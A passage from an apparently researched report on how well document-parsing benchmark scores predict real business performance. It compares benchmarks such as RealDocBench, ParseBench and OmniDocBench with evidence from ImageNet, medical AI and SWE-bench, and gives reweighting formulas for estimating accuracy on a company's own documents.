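| Model | CORD | FUNSD | Registration forms | Advertisement forms | Advertisement forms, fields weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormNet | 97.2 | 84.7 | 90.5 | 43.2 | 86.1 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 96.0 | 84.2 | 89.2 | 46.5 | 87.6 |

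The scores of 43.2 and 46.5 are low because of line items, the rows that list each advertisement with its description, dates and price. They make up about 65% of the labelled values on these forms, and FormNet scores 60 to 70 points lower on them than on the other fields. If each type of field counts equally, both models score above 86.

The method of grouping values into line items explains part of the problem. A simple program goes through the extracted values in order and starts a new item whenever a field type repeats. If the model misses the second item's description, the program attaches the third description to the second item's price, and the mistake continues down the list. A better grouping method might raise the score a lot without changing the model.

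The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* includes scores on its own task, which was to copy the three main financial statements from companies' annual reports. The test kept the page search and the extraction model the same and changed only the parser.

| Parser | OmniDocBench 1.6 | Financial statements, F1 | Income statement only, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 94.87 | 93.73 | 89.40 |
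| MinerU2.5 | 92.98 | 91.50 | 82.60 |
| Infinity-Parser2-Flash | 91.98 | 95.75 | 89.50 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 90.17 | 90.23 | 82.03 |

The three outside parsers rank in the same order as on OmniDocBench, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The team's own parser moves from third place to first after extra training on the company's financial tables before the second test. The benchmark's winner may therefore not be the best choice for a buyer who can train a model on their own documents.

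### Four newer benchmarks

Four benchmarks come closer to business use: *RealDocBench* (Joshi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026), *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and InduOCRBench, introduced in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Documents | Size | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealDocBench | Mortgage, finance, shipping and medical documents, mostly from public archives | 1,356 questions on 581 documents | Every value in the answer |
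| ParseBench | Insurance, finance and government documents, mostly from the web | 2,078 pages from 1,180 documents | Average of five scores for different abilities |
| UNIKIE-BENCH | Pages from public datasets, plus generated forms, receipts, invoices and contracts | 4,472 public and 1,661 generated documents | The exact value in the right field |
| InduOCRBench | Mostly difficult documents from company workflows in 12 industries | 570 documents with 3,402 pages | Closeness to a transcript, and correct answers to questions |

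In RealDocBench, each parser converts a document to text without seeing the questions. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, then answers the questions from each parser's text. One question asks for the car insurance premium in a particular row of a crowded table. The scoring program accepts harmless differences in format, such as 1234 for $1,234. Joshi and colleagues chose hard questions, so a typical field is probably easier. For some medical and tax documents, they filled real blank forms with invented data to protect privacy.

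ParseBench gives equal weight to tables, charts, text, formatting and the location of each element on the page. Zhang and colleagues sampled pages at every level from easy to very hard, so the mix differs from what a business receives on a normal day.

The table shows the systems that appear in both benchmarks, along with the two leaders on RealDocBench. The last column is recalculated from the published scores.

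| System | RealDocBench, single values | RealDocBench, whole answers | ParseBench | ParseBench without charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend, new version | 96.0 | 90.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 87.1 | not tested | not tested |
| LlamaParse Agentic | 92.2 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Extend, older version | 90.8 | 82.5 | 55.8 | 69.3 |
| LlamaParse, low-cost | 89.2 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
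| Reducto | 88.7 | 80.5 | 67.8 | 70.6 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 89.1 | 79.6 | 59.6 | 74.2 |
| Docling | 71.2 | 54.7 | 50.6 | 50.1 |
| Amazon Textract | 70.7 | 54.0 | 47.9 | 58.4 |

The ParseBench score for Extend probably belongs to the older version, because the company announced the new one a month after ParseBench appeared.

Charts strongly affect the ParseBench ranking. Azure scores only 1.6 on them, and without them it would rise from sixth place to second among the 14 systems. As with formulas in OmniDocBench, a company whose documents contain no charts can ignore that part of the score.

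UNIKIE-BENCH tests 15 general vision-language models on extraction from page images. Gemini 3 Pro leads with an F1 of 82.4 on documents from public datasets and 81.7 on generated ones. Qwen3-VL-Plus is second on the public documents at 80.9 but falls to 70.6 on the generated ones. GPT-5 scores 67.2 and 47.4.

Results again differ by document type in ways the average doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks eleventh on the public documents overall but first on the 620 that Ji and colleagues classify as commercial, though it scores only 56.7 on those. Language matters too. GPT-5 scores 64.2 on generated English contracts and 17.5 on Chinese ones.

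### Do good OCR scores lead to good answers?

Many companies parse documents so that employees can ask questions about them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds relevant passages in the parsed text and a language model answers from them. Sun and colleagues tested ten parsers in a RAG system, keeping the search program and language model the same.

The table shows average scores across the parsers for six types of document.

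| Document type | OCR score | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Several fonts | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Formatting that carries meaning | 82.9 | 52.8 |
| Watermarks | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Tables that continue on another page | 40.7 | 63.8 |
| Very wide pages | 28.1 | 49.1 |
| Very long pages | 23.6 | 42.6 |

Watermarked pages and pages with meaningful formatting have similar OCR scores, but the share of correct answers differs by 37 points. A watermark may spoil a few words, but the rest of the page often makes up for them. In one contract, by contrast, someone had crossed out a delivery deadline of 90 days and a penalty of $5,000 a day, and replaced them with 60 days and $2,000. The parser copied all the numbers but lost the crossing-out, so the language model couldn't determine which terms applied and attributed the conflicting terms to drafting errors.

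Sun and colleagues compared the text from PaddleOCR-VL with a perfect transcript to find out where the answers go wrong. On documents with meaningful formatting, using PaddleOCR-VL's text lowered the share of needed evidence that the search found by 10.6 points and answer accuracy by 41.2 points. The system usually found the right passage but misinterpreted it. On very long pages, both measures fell by 20 to 22 points, which means that much of the evidence never reached the language model.

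The OCR score therefore poorly predicts how well a company's system will answer questions about a particular type of document. Within a type, better OCR still leads to more correct answers. For historical books, which Sun and colleagues also included, the share of correct answers ranges from 8.6% with GPT-4o's text to 83.5% with Hunyuan-OCR's.

### Do the rankings agree with OmniDocBench?

According to Zhang and colleagues, only about 6% of OmniDocBench's pages are business documents, and all of those are financial reports. The table uses Kendall's tau, calculated from the published scores, to show how closely OmniDocBench's ranking agrees with the rankings on the tests above.

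| Test | Systems in common | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| InduOCRBench | 10 | 0.51 |
| ParseBench | 6 | -0.07 |
| Infinity-Parser2 team's financial statements, outside parsers only | 3 | 1 |

The average score of the ten systems falls from 86.4 on OmniDocBench to 66.6 on InduOCRBench. Their ranking also changes, with 11 of the 45 pairs of systems switching order. Hunyuan-OCR drops from first to fifth, and PaddleOCR-VL moves into first place.

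Most companies should expect a smaller drop. Sun and colleagues started with 10,000 documents from real workflows, found that simple ones were the most common, and chose mainly difficult types. The average is 82.9 on the ordinary documents they kept for comparison, but the ranking doesn't agree any better, with a tau of 0.42. Several systems are within a point or two of each other here, so small differences could account for some of the switches in rank.

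The ParseBench result depends on very few models. Every pair that switches order includes either GLM-OCR, which can't read charts, or one of the two Infinity-Parser2 models. The result shows that a parser's rank on OmniDocBench is a poor predictor of how well it handles charts and formatting, but it doesn't show that the ranking is useless for plain text.

Too few of the systems tested on RealDocBench have known OmniDocBench scores to calculate a useful tau. PaddleOCR-VL, which scores 92.9 on OmniDocBench in Sun and colleagues' comparison, gets only 59.6% of the values right on RealDocBench. The parser dots.ocr gets 65.4% right when it reads the page in one step and 70.6% when it uses two. UNIKIE-BENCH tests general models, few of which appear in the OmniDocBench results discussed here.

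### Errors that matter in business documents

In one example from UNIKIE-BENCH, a model found the net total on a receipt and returned it as the gross amount. Ji and colleagues also checked whether extracted values appear anywhere in the page's text. Models that did equally well on this check had very different F1 scores, because choosing the right value is a different skill from copying it.

Checkboxes cause the same kind of mistake. On a shipping form, the boxes for "Shipper" and "Consignee" may sit next to each other, and a parser has to attach each mark to the right word. *RealDoc-Bench* (Kim, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account of the benchmark, reports that all the parsers do reasonably well on simple documents, but that differences appear on crowded forms with many checkboxes.

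Systems with similar scores on OmniDocBench can differ widely on handwriting. Hunyuan-OCR and MinerU2.5 are 3.4 points apart on OmniDocBench, but on InduOCRBench's handwritten documents Hunyuan-OCR scores 98.4 and MinerU2.5 scores 72.5. The hardest group in RealDocBench is medical documents, many of which have handwriting and checkboxes. Textract gets 46.9% of the values right on them, and the new version of Extend gets 89.8%.

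Line items are even harder to parse when a table continues onto another page. None of the ten parsers scores above 53.2 on such tables in InduOCRBench. This could be a serious problem for a company that receives long invoices.

There is less evidence about stamps. RealDocBench includes some stamps, but the published results have no separate score for them. Joshi and colleagues removed pages stamped as confidential.

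### From correct fields to correct documents

Suppose a system gets 98% of fields right and each invoice has 20 fields. If errors are independent, the share of invoices with no error is:

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

So about 330 of every 1,000 invoices contain at least one error. Like misread characters, wrong fields tend to cluster on certain pages. The 1,000 invoices have 20,000 fields, of which 400 are wrong. The number of correct invoices depends on how those 400 errors are distributed:

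- If every error is on a different invoice, 60% of the invoices are fully correct.
- If the errors fall on 100 invoices, with four on each, 90% are correct.
- If they fall on only 20 invoices, with every field wrong, 98% are correct.

RealDocBench shows some sign that errors cluster. Its questions ask for an average of 2.8 values, and Textract gets 70.7% of the values right. If every question had the average number of values and errors were independent, Textract would answer about 38% of the questions completely correctly, but it answers 54.0%. Part of the difference arises because some questions ask for only one value, so clustering may not explain all of it.

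The choice of measure can also affect which system looks better. Docling and the two-step version of dots.ocr get nearly the same share of values right (71.2% and 70.6%), but dots.ocr answers 61.4% of the questions completely correctly, compared with 54.7% for Docling. Once someone has opened a document to correct one field, correcting three may take only a little longer, so a company would probably prefer the system whose errors are concentrated in fewer documents.

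Many companies want to know how many documents they can process without human review. *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Stage Claim Document Understanding* (2026) describes staff as the bottleneck in insurance claims because they have to read the documents, extract the data and check the policy. A system that fills in 98% of the fields correctly saves typing, but if nobody knows which 2% are wrong, someone may still have to read every claim.

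The share of documents that need no review depends on accuracy and on how well the system identifies its own doubtful results. Take two systems that each process 1,000 invoices:

- System A gets 900 completely right but can't tell which 100 are wrong. If the company can't accept an error rate of 10%, it has to check all 1,000.
- System B gets only 800 right, but it sends 250 to a person, including 195 of the 200 wrong ones. The other 750 go straight through with five errors, a rate of 0.7%.

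System B is less accurate but saves far more work. None of the four benchmarks reports how many documents a system could process without review at an acceptable error rate. RealDocBench comes closest by requiring whole answers, but one answer covers only part of a document.

### Who made the benchmarks?

Extend and LlamaIndex both sell document parsers, and each ranks its own product first on a benchmark it made. Extend's benchmark is RealDocBench, and LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse, made ParseBench. The Infinity-Parser2 team also came first on its own financial task. UNIKIE-BENCH has several authors who work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but a Google model won. InduOCRBench comes from researchers at the Chinese company Qihoo 360, who tested ten systems from other developers.

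A company can design a benchmark that favours its own product without falsifying anything, because it works on the problems its customers have and then considers those problems important enough to test. ParseBench gives charts and formatting two fifths of the total score. LlamaParse Agentic leads the older Extend parser by 29.1 points overall, but by only 5.6 points on the average of the table and text scores.

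The results also depend on the settings used for competing products. Zhang and colleagues ran Reducto in its standard mode for the main comparison, although its more expensive agentic mode scores about five points higher. They also limited how much some general models could reason, to keep the cost near one cent per page. That limit makes sense for a company with millions of pages, but less so for one that processes a few hundred valuable contracts.

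RealDocBench has a separate test of page layout with nine types of region. Three of the five systems tested have no equivalent of one type, the "key-value" region, so they score zero on it. Joshi and colleagues disclose this. Extend also leads on the other eight types, so including key-value regions doesn't explain its first place. Both companies have published their data and scoring code, so others can repeat the tests with different settings.

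Results for products that neither company sells are easier to trust. Reducto, Azure, Docling and Textract rank in the same order on ParseBench and on RealDocBench's whole answers. On RealDocBench, Reducto and Azure are less than a point apart, as are Docling and Textract, so the order within each pair is uncertain. But Reducto and Azure score about 25 points higher than the other two on RealDocBench, and at least nine points higher on ParseBench.

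A good result on a competitor's benchmark is also more convincing than a win on one's own. LlamaParse Agentic comes third on Extend's RealDocBench, behind Extend's new parser and Claude Opus 4.8, and Extend had no commercial reason to make it look good. The low-cost version of LlamaParse beats Azure by 12.3 points on ParseBench, its maker's own benchmark, but by only 1.2 on RealDocBench, which is within the margin of error.

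## Do benchmark rankings carry over to real use in other fields?

Researchers working with photographs, medical data and software have tested the same models, sometimes hundreds of them, on both benchmarks and other data. These fields therefore offer better evidence than business documents do about when a ranking carries over.

### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for years it was the standard test for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took 10,000 photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to check the categories under the original instructions.

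The table shows six of the more than 60 models they tested.

| Model | Original accuracy, % | New accuracy, % | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking hardly changed. A different model came first, though it had been less than half a point behind the leader on the original test.

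For each point models gained on the original test, they gained about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had tuned their models to the original images over the years, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were a little harder for the models.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also showed how easily the choice of photographs changes the scores. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool, each using a different rule based on the share of workers who had agreed that a photograph belonged in its category. They then compared the models' average accuracy on each set with that on the original test.

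| Rule for choosing photographs | Average agreement | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Same agreement as in the original test | 73% | -11.8 |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | -3.2 |
| Highest agreement in each category | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, but average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. On each set, models' new accuracies rise almost linearly with their old ones. Choosing clear-cut examples, as was done for the RVL-CDIP-N pages, may therefore raise every model's score without changing the ranking much.

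### Why the order can hold when the scores don't

Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical illustration. Suppose each model has a single skill s, and the difficulty of the photographs in a test follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under their assumptions, a model's accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ((s - μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If two models have skills of 2 and 1.5, and every photograph in the old test has difficulty 0 (so μ and σ are both 0), the models score 97.7% and 93.3%. If every photograph in the new test has difficulty 1, they score 84.1% and 69.1%. The better model stays ahead, and its lead grows from 4.4 points to 15.

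The models' ranking can't change in this illustration because every photograph tests the same skill. Reading a tilted invoice may require two skills, recognising characters and following sloping lines. A test with more tilted pages would then favour a different model.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity in other data, using more than 3,000 trained models. They converted each accuracy with the inverse of Φ, known as the probit. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which spreads out accuracies close to 100%. On this scale, the accuracies on old and new data often fall close to a line:

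probit(new accuracy) = u × probit(old accuracy) + v

The numbers u and v are the same for all models in a comparison. If u is positive, models exactly on the line keep their order, however far their scores drop.

Miller and colleagues measured the fit with R², which is 1 when every point is on the line. R² is 0.996 for 219 models tested on the original and rebuilt ImageNet sets, and 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Even when the fit is close over a wide range of models, a tiny deviation from the line can swap two leaders with nearly equal scores.

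### Where the line breaks

Benchmark accuracy was a very poor guide to accuracy at a new hospital when models classified tissue slides from breast cancer patients. The models had to decide whether a small piece of a slide contained tumour tissue. Those with 95% accuracy on slides from hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a hospital outside it. Hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently, and the original scores did not show which models would remain accurate despite these differences.

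Artificial damage can weaken the relation too. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to small photographs, R² fell to 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise that had the same statistical structure as the photographs. So the kind of damage, as well as the amount, affects the ranking, which is another reason to be careful with simulated scans.

Models trained on other data may show a different relationship between accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, without further training, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, and on a rebuilt version of it. These zero-shot classifiers lost less accuracy between the two test sets than models trained on CIFAR-10 did, because they had never learned the peculiarities of the original collection. They still did somewhat worse on the rebuilt set, which suggests that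 its photographs were also harder.

The more recent *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this relation can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data have lower accuracy on data that differ from it. This can happen when the training data contain wrong labels and many features that are irrelevant to the task. To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to rely on something other than the features that determine the right one, which can lower its accuracy when the data change.

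RVL-CDIP has both wrong labels and irrelevant clues, so the reversed ranking of DiT and SigLIP 2 on newer pages looks more like an extreme case of a known problem than a peculiarity of documents.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. They trained models on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, separately and together, and kept Indiana's for an outside test. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it.

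| Training data | Test on new patients from the same source | Test on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both collections seems far better than the other two until it is tested on the Indiana data. Its score of 0.931 is also much higher than its scores on the two hospitals separately, 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

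The difference comes from how common pneumonia was at each hospital. It appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH's. In the combined data, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, there is a 73% chance that the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. A model that only recognises the hospital can rank all such pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the X-rays by hospital, without looking for pneumonia, gives an AUC of 0.861.

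A model trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai.

To check that this shortcut raised the scores, the researchers created training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the models did better than a model trained on balanced data on new patients from those hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana.

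The three models in the table keep their order in Indiana, but this is weak evidence. Only 39 of Indiana's X-rays showed pneumonia, so each AUC there could easily be off by 0.07. In *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia*, four models also did worse on X-rays from a hospital in Hainan than on a public collection from Guangzhou, with F1 dropping by up to 19 points, but the same model was best on both.

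### An alarm for sepsis

Epic, which sells hospital records software, developed a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

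Part of the gap exists because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, while the researchers wanted a definition that is meaningful to doctors and patients. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The model may also have been picking up on doctors' suspicions. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and give antibiotics, and these appear in the patient's record. In a later study, the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before any tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A warning that depends on the doctor's actions comes too late to be of much use, even if it is correct.

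Results for the first version also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model has done much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. It also beat the first version at all four systems, so both the scores and the ranking carried over to real use. Each system had first adjusted the new version to its own past patients, which probably helped.

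The alarm threshold still did not carry over between hospital systems. The sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to raise an alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. False alarms were also common, since only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. A company that copies a confidence threshold from someone else's invoices could likewise find that the threshold doesn't suit its own documents, even if it has bought the best system.

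### From exam questions to patients

Language models have long done well on medical exams. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* notes that OpenAI's o1-preview reached 96% on MedQA, a set of questions based on the American medical licensing exam.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten systems three kinds of task, all in Chinese:

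- 319 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines
- 852 short written cases that state the question and include all the necessary information
- 365 complete laboratory reports from real patients, where the system has to work out what the problem is

Physicians wrote the scoring criteria for each case. A system's score is the share of available points it earns, and an answer with a safety-critical error earns none.

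On the guideline questions, all ten systems scored between 97.5% and 99.7%. Only seven questions separate the best from the worst, so this part of the test can't rank them. Scores ranged from 29.2% to 65.8% on the written cases and from 18.2% to 44.7% on the laboratory reports. The table shows five of the systems.

| System | Written cases, % | Rank | Laboratory reports, % | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
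| Baichuan-M4 | 65.8 | 1 | 37.4 | 2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 45.3 | 2 | 25.2 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 44.8 | 3 | 21.3 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 44.2 | 4 | 34.5 | 3 |
| OpenEvidence | 36.3 | 7 | 44.7 | 1 |

Qwen3.8-Max ranked third on the written cases but second-worst on laboratory reports. Across all ten systems, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.19, on a scale from -1 to 1. With so few systems, the 95% interval runs from -0.51 to 0.73, so the true correlation could be fairly high or even negative.

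The laboratory reports only partly explain the lower scores. Many criteria required the system to name the guideline behind its advice, but the instructions never asked for sources, so a system could reach the right conclusion and still lose points. On the laboratory reports, the systems earned 77.0% of the points for spotting relevant information, 36.6% for applying the right rule and 16.5% for stating the rule with its source. The researchers also had to use OpenEvidence through its website, under different conditions from most of the other systems.

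Other comparisons of general and specialised medical systems have produced conflicting results. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which three general models beat two specialised tools on medical knowledge and on real questions from clinicians. Zhao and colleagues cite another test with real clinical questions, in which a specialised tool came first.

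These tests leave out the patient, who has to describe the symptoms and understand the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios to imagine themselves in. Some used a language model to work out what might be wrong, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

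| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the full scenario, % | Mentions one in conversation with a participant, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

The participants themselves named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Participants often left out symptoms, as in 16 of the 30 first messages the researchers examined, and often failed to pick the right condition from the model's suggestions.

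Command R+ goes from last place to first in conversation, but the margins of error are about six points, so the change in rank may be due to chance. The models' scores on MedQA questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

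A document system can lose information at similar points. An extraction model that does well on clean text may receive an incomplete page, and a clerk may accept a wrong value or override a correct one.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent edits the code, and a problem counts as solved if the edited code passes a set of automatic tests. In real life, the project's maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the software.

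METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice checked whether code that passes tests is also ready to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing changes did not include adequate tests, and three had poor documentation. A person would have needed an estimated 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, compared with the 1.3 hours maintainers took to do the original tasks.

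That study used one model and no actual maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models for 95 problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know which changes were AI-written, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

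On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems. METR puts the maintainers' acceptance rate 34.9 points lower, at about 21%. Since the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human changes, METR divides the acceptance rate by 68%, which raises it to a little over 30% and leaves a gap of 24.2 points. The gap varies by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

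METR's estimates of each model's time horizon offer one way to check whether the order held. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

| Model | Problems passed, of 95 | Time horizon by tests, minutes | Time horizon by maintainers, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
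| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by both standards, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5's code was clearly lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code. The maintainers' estimates are too noisy to rank the middle three models with much confidence, because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks.

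METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that people write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to be the smaller problem on SWE-bench Verified. METR's maintainers looked at 31 failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid solution for only one problem.

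Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can also distort the ranking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends a different one. A model that has memorized the published fix gets credit it could not earn on a new problem.

### Which of these cases do documents resemble?

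Rankings held best when the new data required the same skill as the old data and the models were similar. ImageNet's two test sets have the same categories and source, and most of the classifiers were trained on the same photographs. Similar models also tend to fail on the same images, as Recht and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. Good scans of digital pages are a close parallel, and RankShift found that most pairs of parsers kept their order on them. Another parallel would be next month's invoices from the same suppliers, read by several layout models with the same training data.

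Rankings are more likely to carry over when the data changes moderately than when it changes a lot, provided that the models all lose similar amounts of accuracy, as they did on ImageNet. Tilted photographs of documents are more like the tissue slides in that the losses are uneven, with some parsers reading them almost as well as scans while others fail.

Rankings are especially doubtful when only some of the models have trained on data from the benchmark's source, as on RVL-CDIP. The same applies when a buyer uses OmniDocBench to compare a general model with a parser trained on similar pages.

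Shortcuts always make scores less trustworthy, but they change the ranking only if some models rely on them more than others. The codes stamped on the tobacco documents are a shortcut similar to the hospital cues used by the X-ray models, and removing them along with the other defects hardly changed the ranking of the retrained models. FUNSD's annotated boxes affected the ranking more because only some models depended on them.

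Changing the definition of success can change how models rank even on the same documents, as in RankShift. A company has the same problem if it chooses a system by the share of fields it gets right but needs invoices that are entirely correct. Testing on more invoices won't solve this unless the company also changes what it counts as correct.

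## How can a user estimate performance on their own documents?

A company that knows what kinds of documents it receives can make a first estimate without labelling any of them. It multiplies each type's share of the incoming documents by the system's benchmark score on that type, then adds up the results:

expected score = share₁ × score₁ + share₂ × score₂ + ...

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a study of how unevenly language models perform across tasks, calls this "exposure reweighting" and takes the shares from usage logs. An accounts department could get its own shares by sorting a few hundred recent files by type.

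PureDocBench's scores for clean pages and real captures can serve as an example. If c is the share of captures, a system's expected score is its score on clean pages minus c times the points it loses on captures:

TeleOCR: 87.16 - 18.08c

Gemini 3.6 Flash: 79.97 - 4.24c

The two are equal when c = 7.19 / 13.84 = 0.52, so TeleOCR is ahead when fewer than about 52% of the pages are captures. The table also includes Claude Opus 5.

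| Share of captures | TeleOCR | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.2 | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 81.4 | 79.1 |
| 40% | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
| 52% | 77.8 | 79.0 | 77.8 |
| 80% | 72.7 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| 100% | 69.1 | 75.3 | 75.7 |

Among the three candidates, Claude Opus 5 is the best choice from about 40% to 87%, so it beats both TeleOCR and Gemini at 52%. It leads in this range even though it doesn't rank first on either clean pages or captures.

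These break-even points are sensitive to small errors in the scores. If TeleOCR scored two points higher on a company's captures than on the benchmark's, its break-even point with Gemini would move from 52% to 61%. An office can therefore be fairly confident in choosing between the two if 10% of its pages are photographs, but not if 50% are.

### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that each type of document resembles its counterpart in the benchmark. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a finer version, importance weighting, which gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the current data. This method similarly assumes that the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between an input and its correct answer has not.

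PureDocBench's captures include compressed screenshots and photographs of computer screens, which a haulage company may never receive. The scores also measure whole transcripts, including formulas, instead of the fields on an invoice. The company's photographs could be easier or harder to read than the benchmark's, and no choice of weights would correct for the difference.

Document features can also occur together. If a company's photographed pages are also its only handwritten ones, the company needs a score for photographed handwriting, which it can't work out from separate scores for photographs and handwriting.

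Some documents may have no counterpart in the benchmark. If these make up 15% of the total, the company's overall accuracy could fall anywhere in a 15-point range, even if all the other scores are exact. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) recommends comparing the benchmark with the users' own tasks type by type to find such gaps. The paper is about programming tools, but the same check works for documents.

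Reweighting is therefore an easy way to decide which systems to try, but a company needs to test those systems on its own documents to choose between them.

### Drawing the sample

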